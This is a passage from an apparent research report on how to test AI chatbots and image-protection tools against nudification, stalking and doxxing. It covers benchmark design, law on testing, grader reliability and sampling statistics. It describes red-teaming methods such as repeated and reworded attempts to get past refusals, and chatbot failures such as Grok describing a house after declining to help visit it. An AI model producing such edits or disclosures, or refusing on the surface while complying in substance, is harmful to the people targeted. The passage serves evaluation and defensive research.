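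The researchers ruled out real photographs, even with the subjects' consent, because the procedure could still harm them. Instead they generated 648 full-length pictures of clothed adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings. Every prompt described the same clothes, a long-sleeved shirt and jeans, which makes it easier to compare results between groups.

The experiment still produced nude images of these invented adults. Qiwei and colleagues released only the clothed originals and covered the sensitive areas in the examples they published. They considered the remaining risk justified because this abuse is widespread and nobody knew whether the protections worked against it.

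They measured three properties of each edited picture:

- Sexualisation combines an automatic check for exposed body parts with the share of skin showing, on a scale from 0 to 2.
- Naturalness estimates how convincing the picture is, using a model trained on about 500,000 human choices between images.
- Recognisability compares the face with the one in the original photo, using face-recognition software. A score of 1 means that the two are identical.

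The main result, DefenseScore, is 1 minus half the sexualisation score. For example, a sexualisation score of 0.098 gives a DefenseScore of 0.951, which is close to complete protection.

Qiwei and colleagues chose these three properties because an abuser wants a picture that has them all. Spoiling any one should therefore frustrate the abuser, but the researchers count a defence as successful only if all three scores are low. Being strict about faces makes sense because the abuser still has the original photo, and a weaker likeness does not make the violation proportionally smaller. Naturalness is a weaker measure because the model that scores it tends to rate sexualised pictures higher. A low score is good evidence that an edit failed, but a high score may mean only that the picture is sexual.

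### Why image-similarity scores missed the harm

Earlier studies made the same edit to a protected and an unprotected copy of a photo, and concluded that the protection had worked if the results looked very different. But the difference might be only a blurred background or a change of colour, with the person still naked in both pictures. The unprotected edit also sometimes failed to produce nudity, and in those cases a difference between the results didn't show that the protection had prevented it.

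Two standard measures of pixel similarity, PSNR and SSIM, had correlations of only −0.16 and −0.18 with DefenseScore. A measure that tracked protection well would have a correlation close to −1. PSNR and SSIM each accounted for about 3% of the variation in protection. CLIP similarity, which measures how well a picture matches a written description, did better, with a correlation of −0.55, and accounted for about 30% of the variation. But it is calculated from the whole picture, so pose and background can affect it too.

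The older measures were flawed because they counted every change in the picture, whether or not it had anything to do with nudity. Counting pixels is not itself the mistake, since the skin measurement in BodyBench also does that.

### What the audit of four protections found

Qiwei and colleagues tested four published methods of protecting photos from editing. Each depends on an assumption about which part of a photo the abuser will change. The table shows the results when that assumption was exactly right, and one case where it was wrong. The first row gives the results for the same edits to unprotected photos.

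| Protection | DefenseScore, right assumption | DefenseScore, wrong assumption | Recognisability, right assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Only AdvPaint prevented most of the nudity, and only when its assumption was correct, which nobody posting a photo could guarantee. In the worst case its score fell to 0.28, compared with 0.11 for unprotected photos. DiffVax appears to have helped somewhat, but its noise was plainly visible, making it unsuitable for someone who wants to post a normal picture.

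On average, the edited pictures were more sexualised when the photos had been treated with DiffusionGuard or PhotoGuard than when they had no protection. Unprotected photos scored 0.49, DiffusionGuard scored 0.42, and PhotoGuard did worse than both. Without the unprotected photos for comparison, DiffusionGuard's score might look like partial protection.

Three of the methods did make the faces much harder for software to recognise, which DefenseScore does not measure. But the added noise sometimes caused the automatic checks to miss bare skin, so the protections may be even weaker than they appear. The researchers tested the protections on only one image model, the one they were designed for, and expect the protections to work less well on others.

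### What carries over to a chatbot with an image tool

BodyBench tests protection added to a photo rather than a chatbot's behaviour, and nothing in its experiment could refuse a request. A chatbot can refuse, reword the user's request before passing it to an image tool, or rely on a filter to block the finished picture. Anyone testing a chatbot would need to record what happened at each of these stages.

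Testers would also need to keep refusals separate from the scores for pictures. Suppose a refusal scores 1, a picture that partly undresses someone scores 0.5, and a fully sexualised picture scores 0. A chatbot that refuses half the requests and fully undresses people in the other half would average 0.5. So would one that partly undresses everyone, though the two need different fixes.

The synthetic subjects, controlled variation and measures of harm would be useful in a chatbot test. The equivalent of the unprotected photos is the same chatbot with its safeguards switched off, as in the proposed uplift study for doxxing.

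Synthetic subjects are less suitable for testing whether a chatbot protects real people. The chatbot might detect that a photo is generated and allow the edit because nobody real is in it, or it might have a safeguard that works only for well-known faces. Testers can say that the picture shows a colleague, but this tests the chatbot's response to that claim, not whether it would have recognised a photo of an actual colleague. A chatbot benchmark should also include more varied pictures, such as holiday photos and group shots, since abusers often take images from social media.

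### Where an abusive image begins

A test needs a rule for deciding which pictures count as abusive. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law enacted in May 2025, defines them fairly narrowly. As Qiwei and colleagues summarise it, the picture must show exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, and the person must be identifiable from their face or another feature, such as a tattoo. BodyBench follows this definition closely.

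| Definition | What the picture shows | What a person does with it |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Specified body parts of an identifiable person | Publishes it or threatens to |
| Ding and colleagues | An intimate image, with bikini edits among their examples | Makes it, distributes it or threatens to do either |
| Law in England and Wales | An intimate image, with separate offences for some other pictures | Makes it, asks someone to make it, shares it or threatens to share it |

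The British *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends beyond nudity. Its rules for ordering offenders to delete images list pictures defaced with semen, and pictures of someone breast-feeding, separately from pictures of people in an intimate state. The person in a defaced picture may be fully dressed. As of the text published in August 2026, the rules on deletion were not yet in force, and those on defaced images were only partly in force.

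#### Clothed but sexualised edits

A benchmark based on the American definition would pass a chatbot that edited a photo of a colleague to show them in a bikini. But in the study of Grok on X, the most common type of request was for more revealing clothing. Ding and colleagues also cite reporting that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to make bikini pictures from photos of women.

BodyBench's score would also make such an edit look fairly harmless. If the software found no exposed body part but skin covered 60% of the body, sexualisation would be 0.6 and DefenseScore would be 0.7. Three of the four protections scored lower than that even with the right assumption.

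Testers could check whether an edit makes an identifiable person more sexualised than in the original. A beach photo would pass if the edit changed only the sky, and an office photo would fail if the edit replaced a suit with underwear. The benchmark also needs legitimate clothing edits, such as showing a shop's customer in a different coat, to measure over-refusal.

This rule still leaves out pictures that are dangerous only in some communities, such as one edited to remove a woman's headscarf. Testers should report these under a separate label, because a measure of bare skin can't detect them.

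#### Edits made in small steps

A series of edits can end in an abusive picture even though each change looks minor. The grader should compare every result with both the previous version and the photo the user first uploaded. As with conversations about stalking, it should also record when the chatbot first gave harmful help. Half the sequences should be harmless, such as one in which a user adjusts the length of a coat several times.

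#### Humiliation without sexual content

A fake picture can also humiliate someone without being sexual, for instance by showing a former partner bruised, drunk or in handcuffs. This fits the broad definition of image-based abuse but is harder to test, because the same handcuffs edit may be political satire when it shows a prime minister and part of a campaign to discredit someone when it shows an ex-wife.

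Who the target is and what the user plans to do with the picture therefore matter more here than in a test for nudity. A benchmark could begin with cases where the target is a private individual and the user states an intention to shame or frighten them. It should score these cases separately, because people will disagree about them more often, and combining the scores would make the results for sexual images harder to interpret.

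### Who may test in Britain

Until recently, British law did not specifically protect people who test for abusive images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that companies were either barred from testing for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) pointed out that testers could commit an offence even by accident.

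Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act is meant to change this. Since 29 June 2026, it has allowed ministers to create a legal defence for testers they authorise, but only through regulations approved by Parliament. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December 2026, so a company or charity that generates an illegal image in a test can't yet rely on the new defence.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as organisations that might qualify for authorisation. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, expected only a few organisations to receive it. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it, and the regulations could make it an offence to break the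 conditions. AISI planned to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

The defence could cover many offences, including making, requesting and sharing intimate images of adults, and several offences involving images of children. The list also includes possession of written guidance on abusing children, so the defence could protect people who test a chatbot's text.

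The protection for authorised testers does not cover a new offence, which also took effect on 29 June, of making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. A person charged with this offence can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Testing would be an obvious step, so developers now have a strong reason to test, although the law does not yet fully permit it. People who assist the regulator Ofcom with its online safety work have a separate defence, but only to the tool offence. Ministers can extend the authorised testers' protection to more offences if Parliament approves.

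Even when the regulations arrive, they will allow testing but not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

### Who may test in the United States

American testers have no comparable federal scheme. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, explains that federal law bans both child pornography and obscene pictures of minors. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, the obscenity law can apply even when the child is invented, so using a synthetic face does not make such a test legally safe.

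Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but the exemption can't protect anyone from federal prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn told the publication that red teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs". She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour law that would shield responsible testers from prosecution. According to Newser, she compares the situation to computer security, where the Justice Department moved to protect good-faith researchers in 2022, only after major attacks by Russian hackers.

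Congress does not appear to have passed such a law as of December 2026. One Senate bill would protect companies that act in good faith under new guidelines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*, but it concerns removing abuse material from training data, not testing what a finished model can produce.

A safe harbour would remove an obstacle to testing, but it wouldn't make companies want to test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about Pfefferkorn's proposal, supports the change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. Testers can check, without generating anything, whether a chatbot refuses to put adult women in bikinis, and legal risk over images of children can't explain a failure to do that.

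Federal law is less strict about images of adults. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing images, so it largely doesn't apply to a picture that never leaves a laboratory. A House bill would also ban producing them, but it had only been introduced when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed it in March 2026. State laws are harder to predict. Ding and colleagues found that several states criminalise creating these images without clearly defining the creator, who could be the person who typed the request, the company that supplied the model or both.

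### Grading the decision before any image exists

Testers can avoid most of these problems by stopping the process before it produces a picture. A developer can replace the image tool with a dummy that records the chatbot's instruction and returns nothing. The chatbot fails if it passes on an instruction to undress someone, and the grader can also record whether it refuses or changes the request into something harmless.

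This is the best method for most tests, because it allows thousands of attempts without creating any abusive images. But it shows only whether the chatbot tried to help. A filter might have blocked the picture afterwards, or an image model might have sexualised someone in response to an innocent instruction. Developers can check the filter separately with pictures they may lawfully use, but they have to generate images to find out whether the image model sexualises people unasked.

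Outside auditors usually can't install a dummy tool in a commercial product, and sending the test request may itself be a legal risk. In England and Wales it is an offence to request a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, and a prosecutor might argue that this covers typing the request into a chatbot, even one that refuses.

For images of children, most testers can do little more than grade the model's decision. AISI writes that most companies have had to use "indirect and imperfect methods" because they can't lawfully test directly. Only authorised testers should attempt more, and in Britain they will have to wait for the regulations.

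### Synthetic faces and consenting adults

When testers need to see the finished picture, synthetic adults are the safest choice, as invented people are for doxxing tests. But because a synthetic person has no date of birth, testers can't prove that someone who looks like a minor in an edited picture is an adult. The original pictures should therefore show people who are clearly well into adulthood, and the test should stop if the results begin to look younger.

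Testing with invented people still carries some legal risk, even when they are adults. The Crime and Policing Act will ban pornographic images of strangulation if a reasonable viewer would think the people in them were real. Testers should therefore limit the kinds of picture they ask for.

Synthetic images are also connected to real people. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have found non-consensual intimate images, and even known child sexual abuse material, in large datasets used to train image models. A model may be able to draw an invented naked person partly because its developers trained it on such images.

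Tests with consenting adults can show whether a product protects a real person's face, which tests with synthetic subjects can't. Qiwei and colleagues reject this option for nudification. Adults can agree to appear in sexual images, and their consent would remove the main legal objection. But a volunteer can't know in advance what a model will produce, and withdrawing consent later won't delete a copy from a company's servers. An employee whose manager asks for volunteers may also find it hard to say no.

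Relying on volunteers' consent works much better when the image tool is a dummy that produces no picture. An adult volunteer can supply an ordinary clothed photo, and the tester can record whether the chatbot agrees to sexualise it. The volunteer risks little more than having a photo uploaded, and the test still involves a real person whom the product ought to protect.

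## How far the scores can be trusted

Most tests in this field have run too few attempts. Replacing an image tool with a dummy makes it practical to run thousands. A larger test can still mislead if the grader makes mistakes or the test cases barely resemble what abusers ask for.

### Small samples

A model that passes all 30 cases in a cell of the coverage grid could still have a failure rate as high as 9.5%. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate only if a model with that rate would pass all 30 cases less than 5% of the time. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row. The exact number is 299, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

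A perfect score on AIR-Bench's 18 or so doxxing prompts would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 15%. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category, a perfect score would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only for the category as a whole.

These limits also assume that the cases are unrelated. If a tester writes ten versions of each request, a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ measures how closely their results match, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, 300 cases count as about 158 unrelated ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. If all ten versions of each request got the same verdict, the 300 cases would count as only 30. Kaur treats the correction as a rough approximation, but it shows why rewording old prompts is a poor way to enlarge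 a benchmark.

Comparing two models takes far more prompts. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, a tester would detect that difference less than one time in five.

The failures that researchers have found in this field are often common enough to detect with relatively few test cases. In the Barcelona study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified abuse in response to 3.4% of requests. At that rate, about 90 unrelated cases would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A stalking benchmark of a few hundred varied cases could therefore be informative, whereas one for a very rare catastrophe might need hundreds of thousands.

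In red teaming, a hundred messages from one tester count as a single attempt to break the model if the tester chooses each message based on the last reply. A failed attempt is stronger evidence that the model is safe the more often the same tester would succeed against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur points out that developers often build unsafe models for comparison but almost never publish how often testers break them.

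### Repeated attempts

Because a chatbot's answers vary, an abuser who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Real attempts may not be independent. A 1% failure rate could mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a refused request is useless, but rewording it may help. The Barcelona results look more like the second case, since nearly all of the requests that succeeded did so again a week later. A benchmark that sends each prompt only once can't distinguish between the two cases.

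Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent four models the same 90 prompts from AIR-Bench, five from each of 18 categories, including non-consensual nudity and privacy. The study first collected three responses to each prompt, then 100 at the same setting. In all four models, fewer prompts got through 100 responses without a failure than got through three, so some prompts that had looked safe after three attempts evidently produced unsafe responses some of the time.

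The headline comparison is less convincing. Gemma 3N, a small open model from Google, scored 0.978 out of 1 in the first stage but failed 19.5% of the time in the second. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and failed 7.8% of the time. Taking more samples makes an average steadier but doesn't tend to lower it. Part of the gap arises because the first stage gave half marks to responses that neither refused nor gave harmful help, while the second counted them as failures. This difference in scoring accounts for less than half of Gemma's gap, so the two stages may also have differed in other ways.

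The definition of "failure" was also broad, covering gibberish and any reply to a harmful request that lacked an explicit refusal. A chatbot could therefore have failed even if it talked a man out of shaming a woman who had rejected him. If only harmful content counts, the failure rates drop to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS.

Testing each prompt many times is cheap. Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and put the cost of generating and grading 50 responses to each of 225 prompts at about 95 cents per model. A stalking benchmark could easily report both the average failure rate and the share of prompts that failed at least once in 50 attempts.

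### Checking a model grader against people

When there are thousands of responses to grade, testers usually have a model do it. To check the model, they have people grade a sample of the responses and calculate the percentage of verdicts that match. This percentage can be very misleading when harmful responses are rare, because a grader that labeled every response safe would still agree with people nearly all the time.

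Kappa corrects the agreement between labellers for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) provides an extreme example. Pairs of people labelled private Instagram messages as harassment or not, and their labels matched 97.2% of the time. But both people labelled almost every message "not harassment", and the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96.8% agreement, so kappa was only 0.11.

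People also disagree with one another, so the grader's kappa should be compared with the kappa between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour by chatbots, the model grader's kappa with people was 0.71, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.76. The grader therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Both could still be wrong, because people without specialist knowledge of abuse may all approve the same dangerous advice.

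Agreement in one area is weak evidence of agreement in another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six model graders in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* and found them more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. They also translated responses into five languages to see whether the verdicts changed. For the advice, one grader's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time across languages, but its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09 on a scale similar to kappa. The study did not test stalking, but many requests from stalkers resemble the advice more than the overt violence because the danger depends on context.

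The choice of grader can change a score more than any difference between models. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks whose categories all came from AI companies' usage policies, and used each benchmark's grader on 13 open models' responses to all five sets of prompts. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own grader marked 97% of the responses unsafe, while the other four graders each marked between 12% and 45% unsafe. Across the study, changing the grader generally moved scores more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers call this suggestive because they tested so few models.

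#### Errors when real failures are rare

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, the grader will flag 6.7% of all responses, and most of those flags will be false alarms. If a later version of the model halves the true failure rate to 1%, the grader will still flag 5.9%, so the score will greatly understate the improvement.

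A tester who knows both of the grader's error rates can estimate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the difference between the grader's detection and false-alarm rates. Here that gives (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that is really 6%, the result is 0.8%. It is usually better to have people check every flagged response, as Fontana and colleagues did for Grok's images, and a random sample of the others to look for missed cases.

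Graders can also make one kind of error more often than the other. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a model's labels for hate speech with people's and found that 86.4% matched. The model labelled 748 harmless texts as hate and 270 hateful ones as harmless, so using it as a grader would make most models look worse than they are.

### Fluent but useless, brief but dangerous

A grader may score a harmless reply as harmful because it promises help that it never gives. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for graders, included replies that announced a step-by-step guide and stopped there. The grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used safety benchmark, gave these replies an average harmfulness score of 0.96 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat such replies as harmless. A grader could make the same mistake with a long surveillance plan made up of generalities.

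A grader that looks for detailed, practical guidance may pass a reply that reveals someone's new address, because the address takes one line and contains no instructions. For doxxing, the grader needs a list of the dangerous facts in advance. The tester can easily supply one in a closed test with invented people, because the tester wrote the facts.

Refusals can mislead graders too. *HarmMetric Eval* found that one grader underestimated the harm in replies that began by refusing and then complied. Grok gave a similar answer when it declined to help someone visit an athlete's house but described the house anyway.

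Before grading a new model, testers can give the grader a few dozen replies whose correct verdicts they know. These should include a reply that promises help but gives none, an address with no other text, a refusal that reveals a location, and a long but safe answer. A grader that gets them wrong needs new instructions, even if it agreed well with people on an ordinary sample.

### The target's gender and the grader

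A grader may also judge the same conduct differently depending on who does it to whom. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) tested this with 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. Each post described a conflict between two people, one of them identifiable as the victim. The researchers made four versions of each post by changing the genders, then asked four models whether each version described partner violence and whether the perpetrator intended to exert power and control.

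The table shows how often each model answered yes for couples of a man and a woman.

| Model | Violence, female victim | Violence, male victim | Intent to control, female victim | Intent to control, male victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 21.7% |

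All four models recognised violence less often when a woman had abused a man, though for Gemini and Llama the difference was under one percentage point. Llama's answers about intent changed much more. The study also covered same-sex couples, but Gemini's published figures for two women and for two men are identical in every column, which is probably a mistake.

The study did not establish which posts really described violence, so it can't show which answers were wrong. GPT may have missed violence against men, or found violence against women where there was none. Some of the difference could be defensible if a threat is more frightening when it comes from the physically stronger person. Prama and colleagues attribute the pattern to biases in online training data, which is plausible, but they did not test that explanation.

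The differences between models were much larger than those between genders. Gemini flagged technology-facilitated abuse in 16.9% of the posts where a man had abused a woman, while Grok flagged it in 1.5%. Testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot depending on which of these two models they used to grade it.

The models in this study judged people's stories rather than chatbots' replies, so the results are only indirect evidence about graders. They matter most for tests that vary the target's gender. Suppose a chatbot is equally willing to help monitor a husband or a wife, but the grader recognises the monitoring of a husband as abuse less often. The chatbot would then appear to protect men better in the published scores. Testers can check for this by swapping only the genders in a finished exchange and grading both versions.

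### Whether a score predicts harm

Even a precise score from a reliable grader may not measure what its name suggests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the tests in HELM Safety, which combines several benchmarks, measured a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four relevant prompt sets were so easy that they could not separate the models, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%.

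The fourth was HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%. The researchers used results from 81 models to test whether one underlying ability could predict which items a model would pass. Predictions were clearly better when they allowed for several abilities, such as one for each of HarmBench's seven subjects. HarmBench's overall score can therefore hide a particular weakness. Only 25 of the 398 items that Stewart and colleagues analysed concerned harassment, so a model could fail all of them and lose only about six percentage points.

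Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks disagree more on some subjects than on others. They compared how different benchmarks ranked the same 13 models within a category, using a correlation in which 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.85 for adult content, 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. The benchmarks may have tested different things under the same label. One source of disagreement was a question about how surveillance cameras could be used to obtain private information, where some graders penalised any real explanation and others only practical steps. A claim that a model is "safe on privacy" therefore depends heavily on the benchmark behind it, which is a problem for anyone using such scores to judge doxxing.

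Estimating actual harm from a score is harder still, and halving the score may not halve the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. According to the review, most scores stand in for harm, but nobody has checked them against real outcomes.

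One proposal is to multiply a chatbot's failure rate on a type of harmful request by how common that type is in real use. A chatbot that fails on 5% of stalking requests and receives 100 of them a month gives five harmful answers, while one that fails on only 2% but receives 1,000 gives 20. This would clearly improve on the raw score, but someone still has to count the requests, and the result would measure harmful answers rather than people harmed. Some users never act on an answer, and others could have caused harm without it.

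The test cases may also differ from what people type. Kaur compared prompts from two popular benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most real users are not abusers, so some difference is expected. Testing whether the prompts resemble abusers' requests would require a large public collection of such requests, and Kaur knows of none.

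#### Why nobody has linked scores to incidents

No published study appears to have tested whether models with better scores are involved in fewer cases of stalking, doxxing or image-based abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more generally that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses when people used them.

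Such a study would need a count of incidents, but most go unrecorded. A victim may not know that the stalker used a chatbot, and the police may have no reason to ask.

Suppose chatbots help in 1,000 cases of stalking in a year. If 29% of the victims go to the police, as in the 2019 American survey, and the police record the chatbot's role in a tenth of those cases, the official count is 29. If better safeguards prevented 200 of the 1,000 cases, the count would fall to about 23. Random year-to-year variation could easily produce the same drop. The count could even rise after a real improvement, if a well-publicised prosecution led more victims to come forward or more detectives to look at chat histories.

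AI companies could check whether models that score well on a benchmark also give fewer harmful answers in a sample of real conversations, with proper protection for users' privacy. This would be easier than testing whether the scores predict harm to targets. A benchmark that failed the check would be unlikely to predict that harm, but one that passed would still need evidence about what users did next.

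### Whether to publish the test cases

If testers publish their cases, developers can train models on them, either deliberately or by scraping the web. A model may then learn to refuse the published wording but still help with a slightly different request. Abusers could also get ideas from the cases. They would learn little from a short request, but could learn more from a scripted conversation that shows how someone's approach develops. A model's harmful answers are the most dangerous part to release.

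Keeping test cases secret avoids these problems, but outsiders then can't tell whether the cases are realistic, correctly labelled or even about stalking. Stewart and colleagues could discover that HarmBench mixes several abilities only because HELM Safety publishes its results item by item. Khan and Hadfield-Menell needed the prompts and grading instructions of all five benchmarks, and if those had been secret, readers could not have checked the scores.

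An independent body could hold the cases instead, as Kaur recommends. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks involve image analysis unrelated to abuse, but the same arrangement could work for a stalking benchmark. The testers could publish the category list, the grading instructions, the number of cases for each tactic and a small sample of cases. They could let survivors' organisations and outside researchers inspect the rest under supervision.

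The published sample would also help show whether developers had trained on it. If a model passed 98% of the published cases but only 85% of hidden ones written to the same design, its training probably included the published cases. With 300 unrelated cases in each group, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

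## Who should have the final say over the categories

An independent body can hold a benchmark's test cases, but somebody still has to decide which replies count as failures. Suppose a man angry about a planning decision asks a chatbot for the home address of the council member who cast the deciding vote, so that he can post it online. The address is in a public property register, and publishing it is legal where they live.

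People can have good reasons to want this address. A reporter might check whether the council member lives in the district she represents, or whether the decision raises the value of her house. But posting the address could bring a crowd to her door, or a former partner she has been avoiding. Existing rules differ on this case. AILuminate's exception for public information would let a chatbot reveal the address, while eSafety's definition of doxxing depends on whether the user intends harm.

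### What each candidate knows and leaves out

Five kinds of organisation have a plausible claim to settle such questions.

| Candidate | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How people use their products | Owners, customers and courts | Harm to people who aren't users, and problems that are expensive to fix |
| Legislatures and regulators | Complaints, court cases and evidence they can demand from companies | Voters and courts | Harm that is legal, and abuse that is newer than the law |
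| Standards consortia | What testers can measure consistently across many products | Their members | Harms on which the members disagree |
| Survivor organisations | How abusers behave and what happens to their targets | The people they help, trustees and donors | Legitimate uses of the same information, and people who never contact them |
| Independent researchers | How to design and check a test | Universities, funders and other researchers | Situations outside their own experience |

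Developers know the most about what users actually ask. In 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, tested how 77 versions of AI systems respond to simulated users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health, which it used to make the simulations more realistic. Anyone writing a category for doxxing would need similar help to learn how often people ask for officials' addresses and how they word the request. But the council member is not the developer's customer, and she may never find out that a chatbot supplied her address. A developer may choose whichever rule is easiest to apply. If the developer refuses to give out any home address, it protects her but also turns away the reporter.

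Unlike the others, a legislature can claim to speak for the public, and researchers can build a test from its list. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against the harm categories in a Canadian bill. They report that about one in three of their attempts, each made over several turns, ended with the product producing or helping to produce harmful content. But a list limited to illegal conduct would leave out the council member's address. Legislators also have a personal interest in this case because they are public officials too. They might protect officials' addresses more strictly than those of people hiding from a violent partner, who usually need the protection more.

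Members of a consortium have to agree on a category before it goes on the list. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* describes the group that wrote MLCommons' first list as industry and academic researchers, engineers and practitioners. Such a group could easily accept an exception for public information, because it is simple to apply and no company has to defend withholding a public record, but people who work with women in hiding would probably have objected to it.

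Survivor organisations would be more likely to protect the address, since they know abusers search public records. But they rarely hear from people who needed an address for a good reason, so they may underestimate how much a strict rule would hinder the reporter. They may also know little about threats against politicians, which often come from strangers.

A recent interview study found that independent researchers tend to choose categories from a narrow range of experience. This weakens the case for giving them the final say, even though they have no product to protect and no clients to represent.

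### What the people who build the tests overlook

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The researchers identified 107 suitable people, mainly through two public repositories, and invited 76 of them, starting with those whose work was most widely downloaded and cited. Of the 22 who agreed, 12 had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones.

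All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, so they valued finding many different prompts that worked.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that these practitioners overlook the context of a request, the type of interaction and the people at risk. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages. They also tended to assess risk for people in general, without asking who in particular might be harmed. All of this matters for the council member, who may live alone or have police protection. The man asking for her address may have spent the previous ten messages describing how she ruined his life.

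Some practitioners chose categories by personal judgement. One concentrated on illegal activity, which they considered the most important and straightforward kind of harm, and thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Someone following that rule would never write a test about a lawfully public address. Another practitioner's team listed stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Practitioners who reused a dataset generally accepted its definitions, so one team's early choice could shape many later tests.

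The study provides little evidence about developers' own red teams, because only three participants worked in industry. It also excluded work on images. One participant described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which suggests at least some of the interviews took place around 2024. Practice may have changed since then.

Researchers are also less independent of developers than they look. One participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's models after OpenAI flagged the lab's red teaming as a breach of its terms.

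### Asking the targets of a prejudice to test for it

An obvious remedy is to bring in people who have experienced the harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they do the testing themselves. The study recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, which are known by the derogatory term *jibangdae*. Many South Koreans assume that people from these universities are less able, and outsiders may not recognise this as prejudice because it can pass for a fair judgement of merit.

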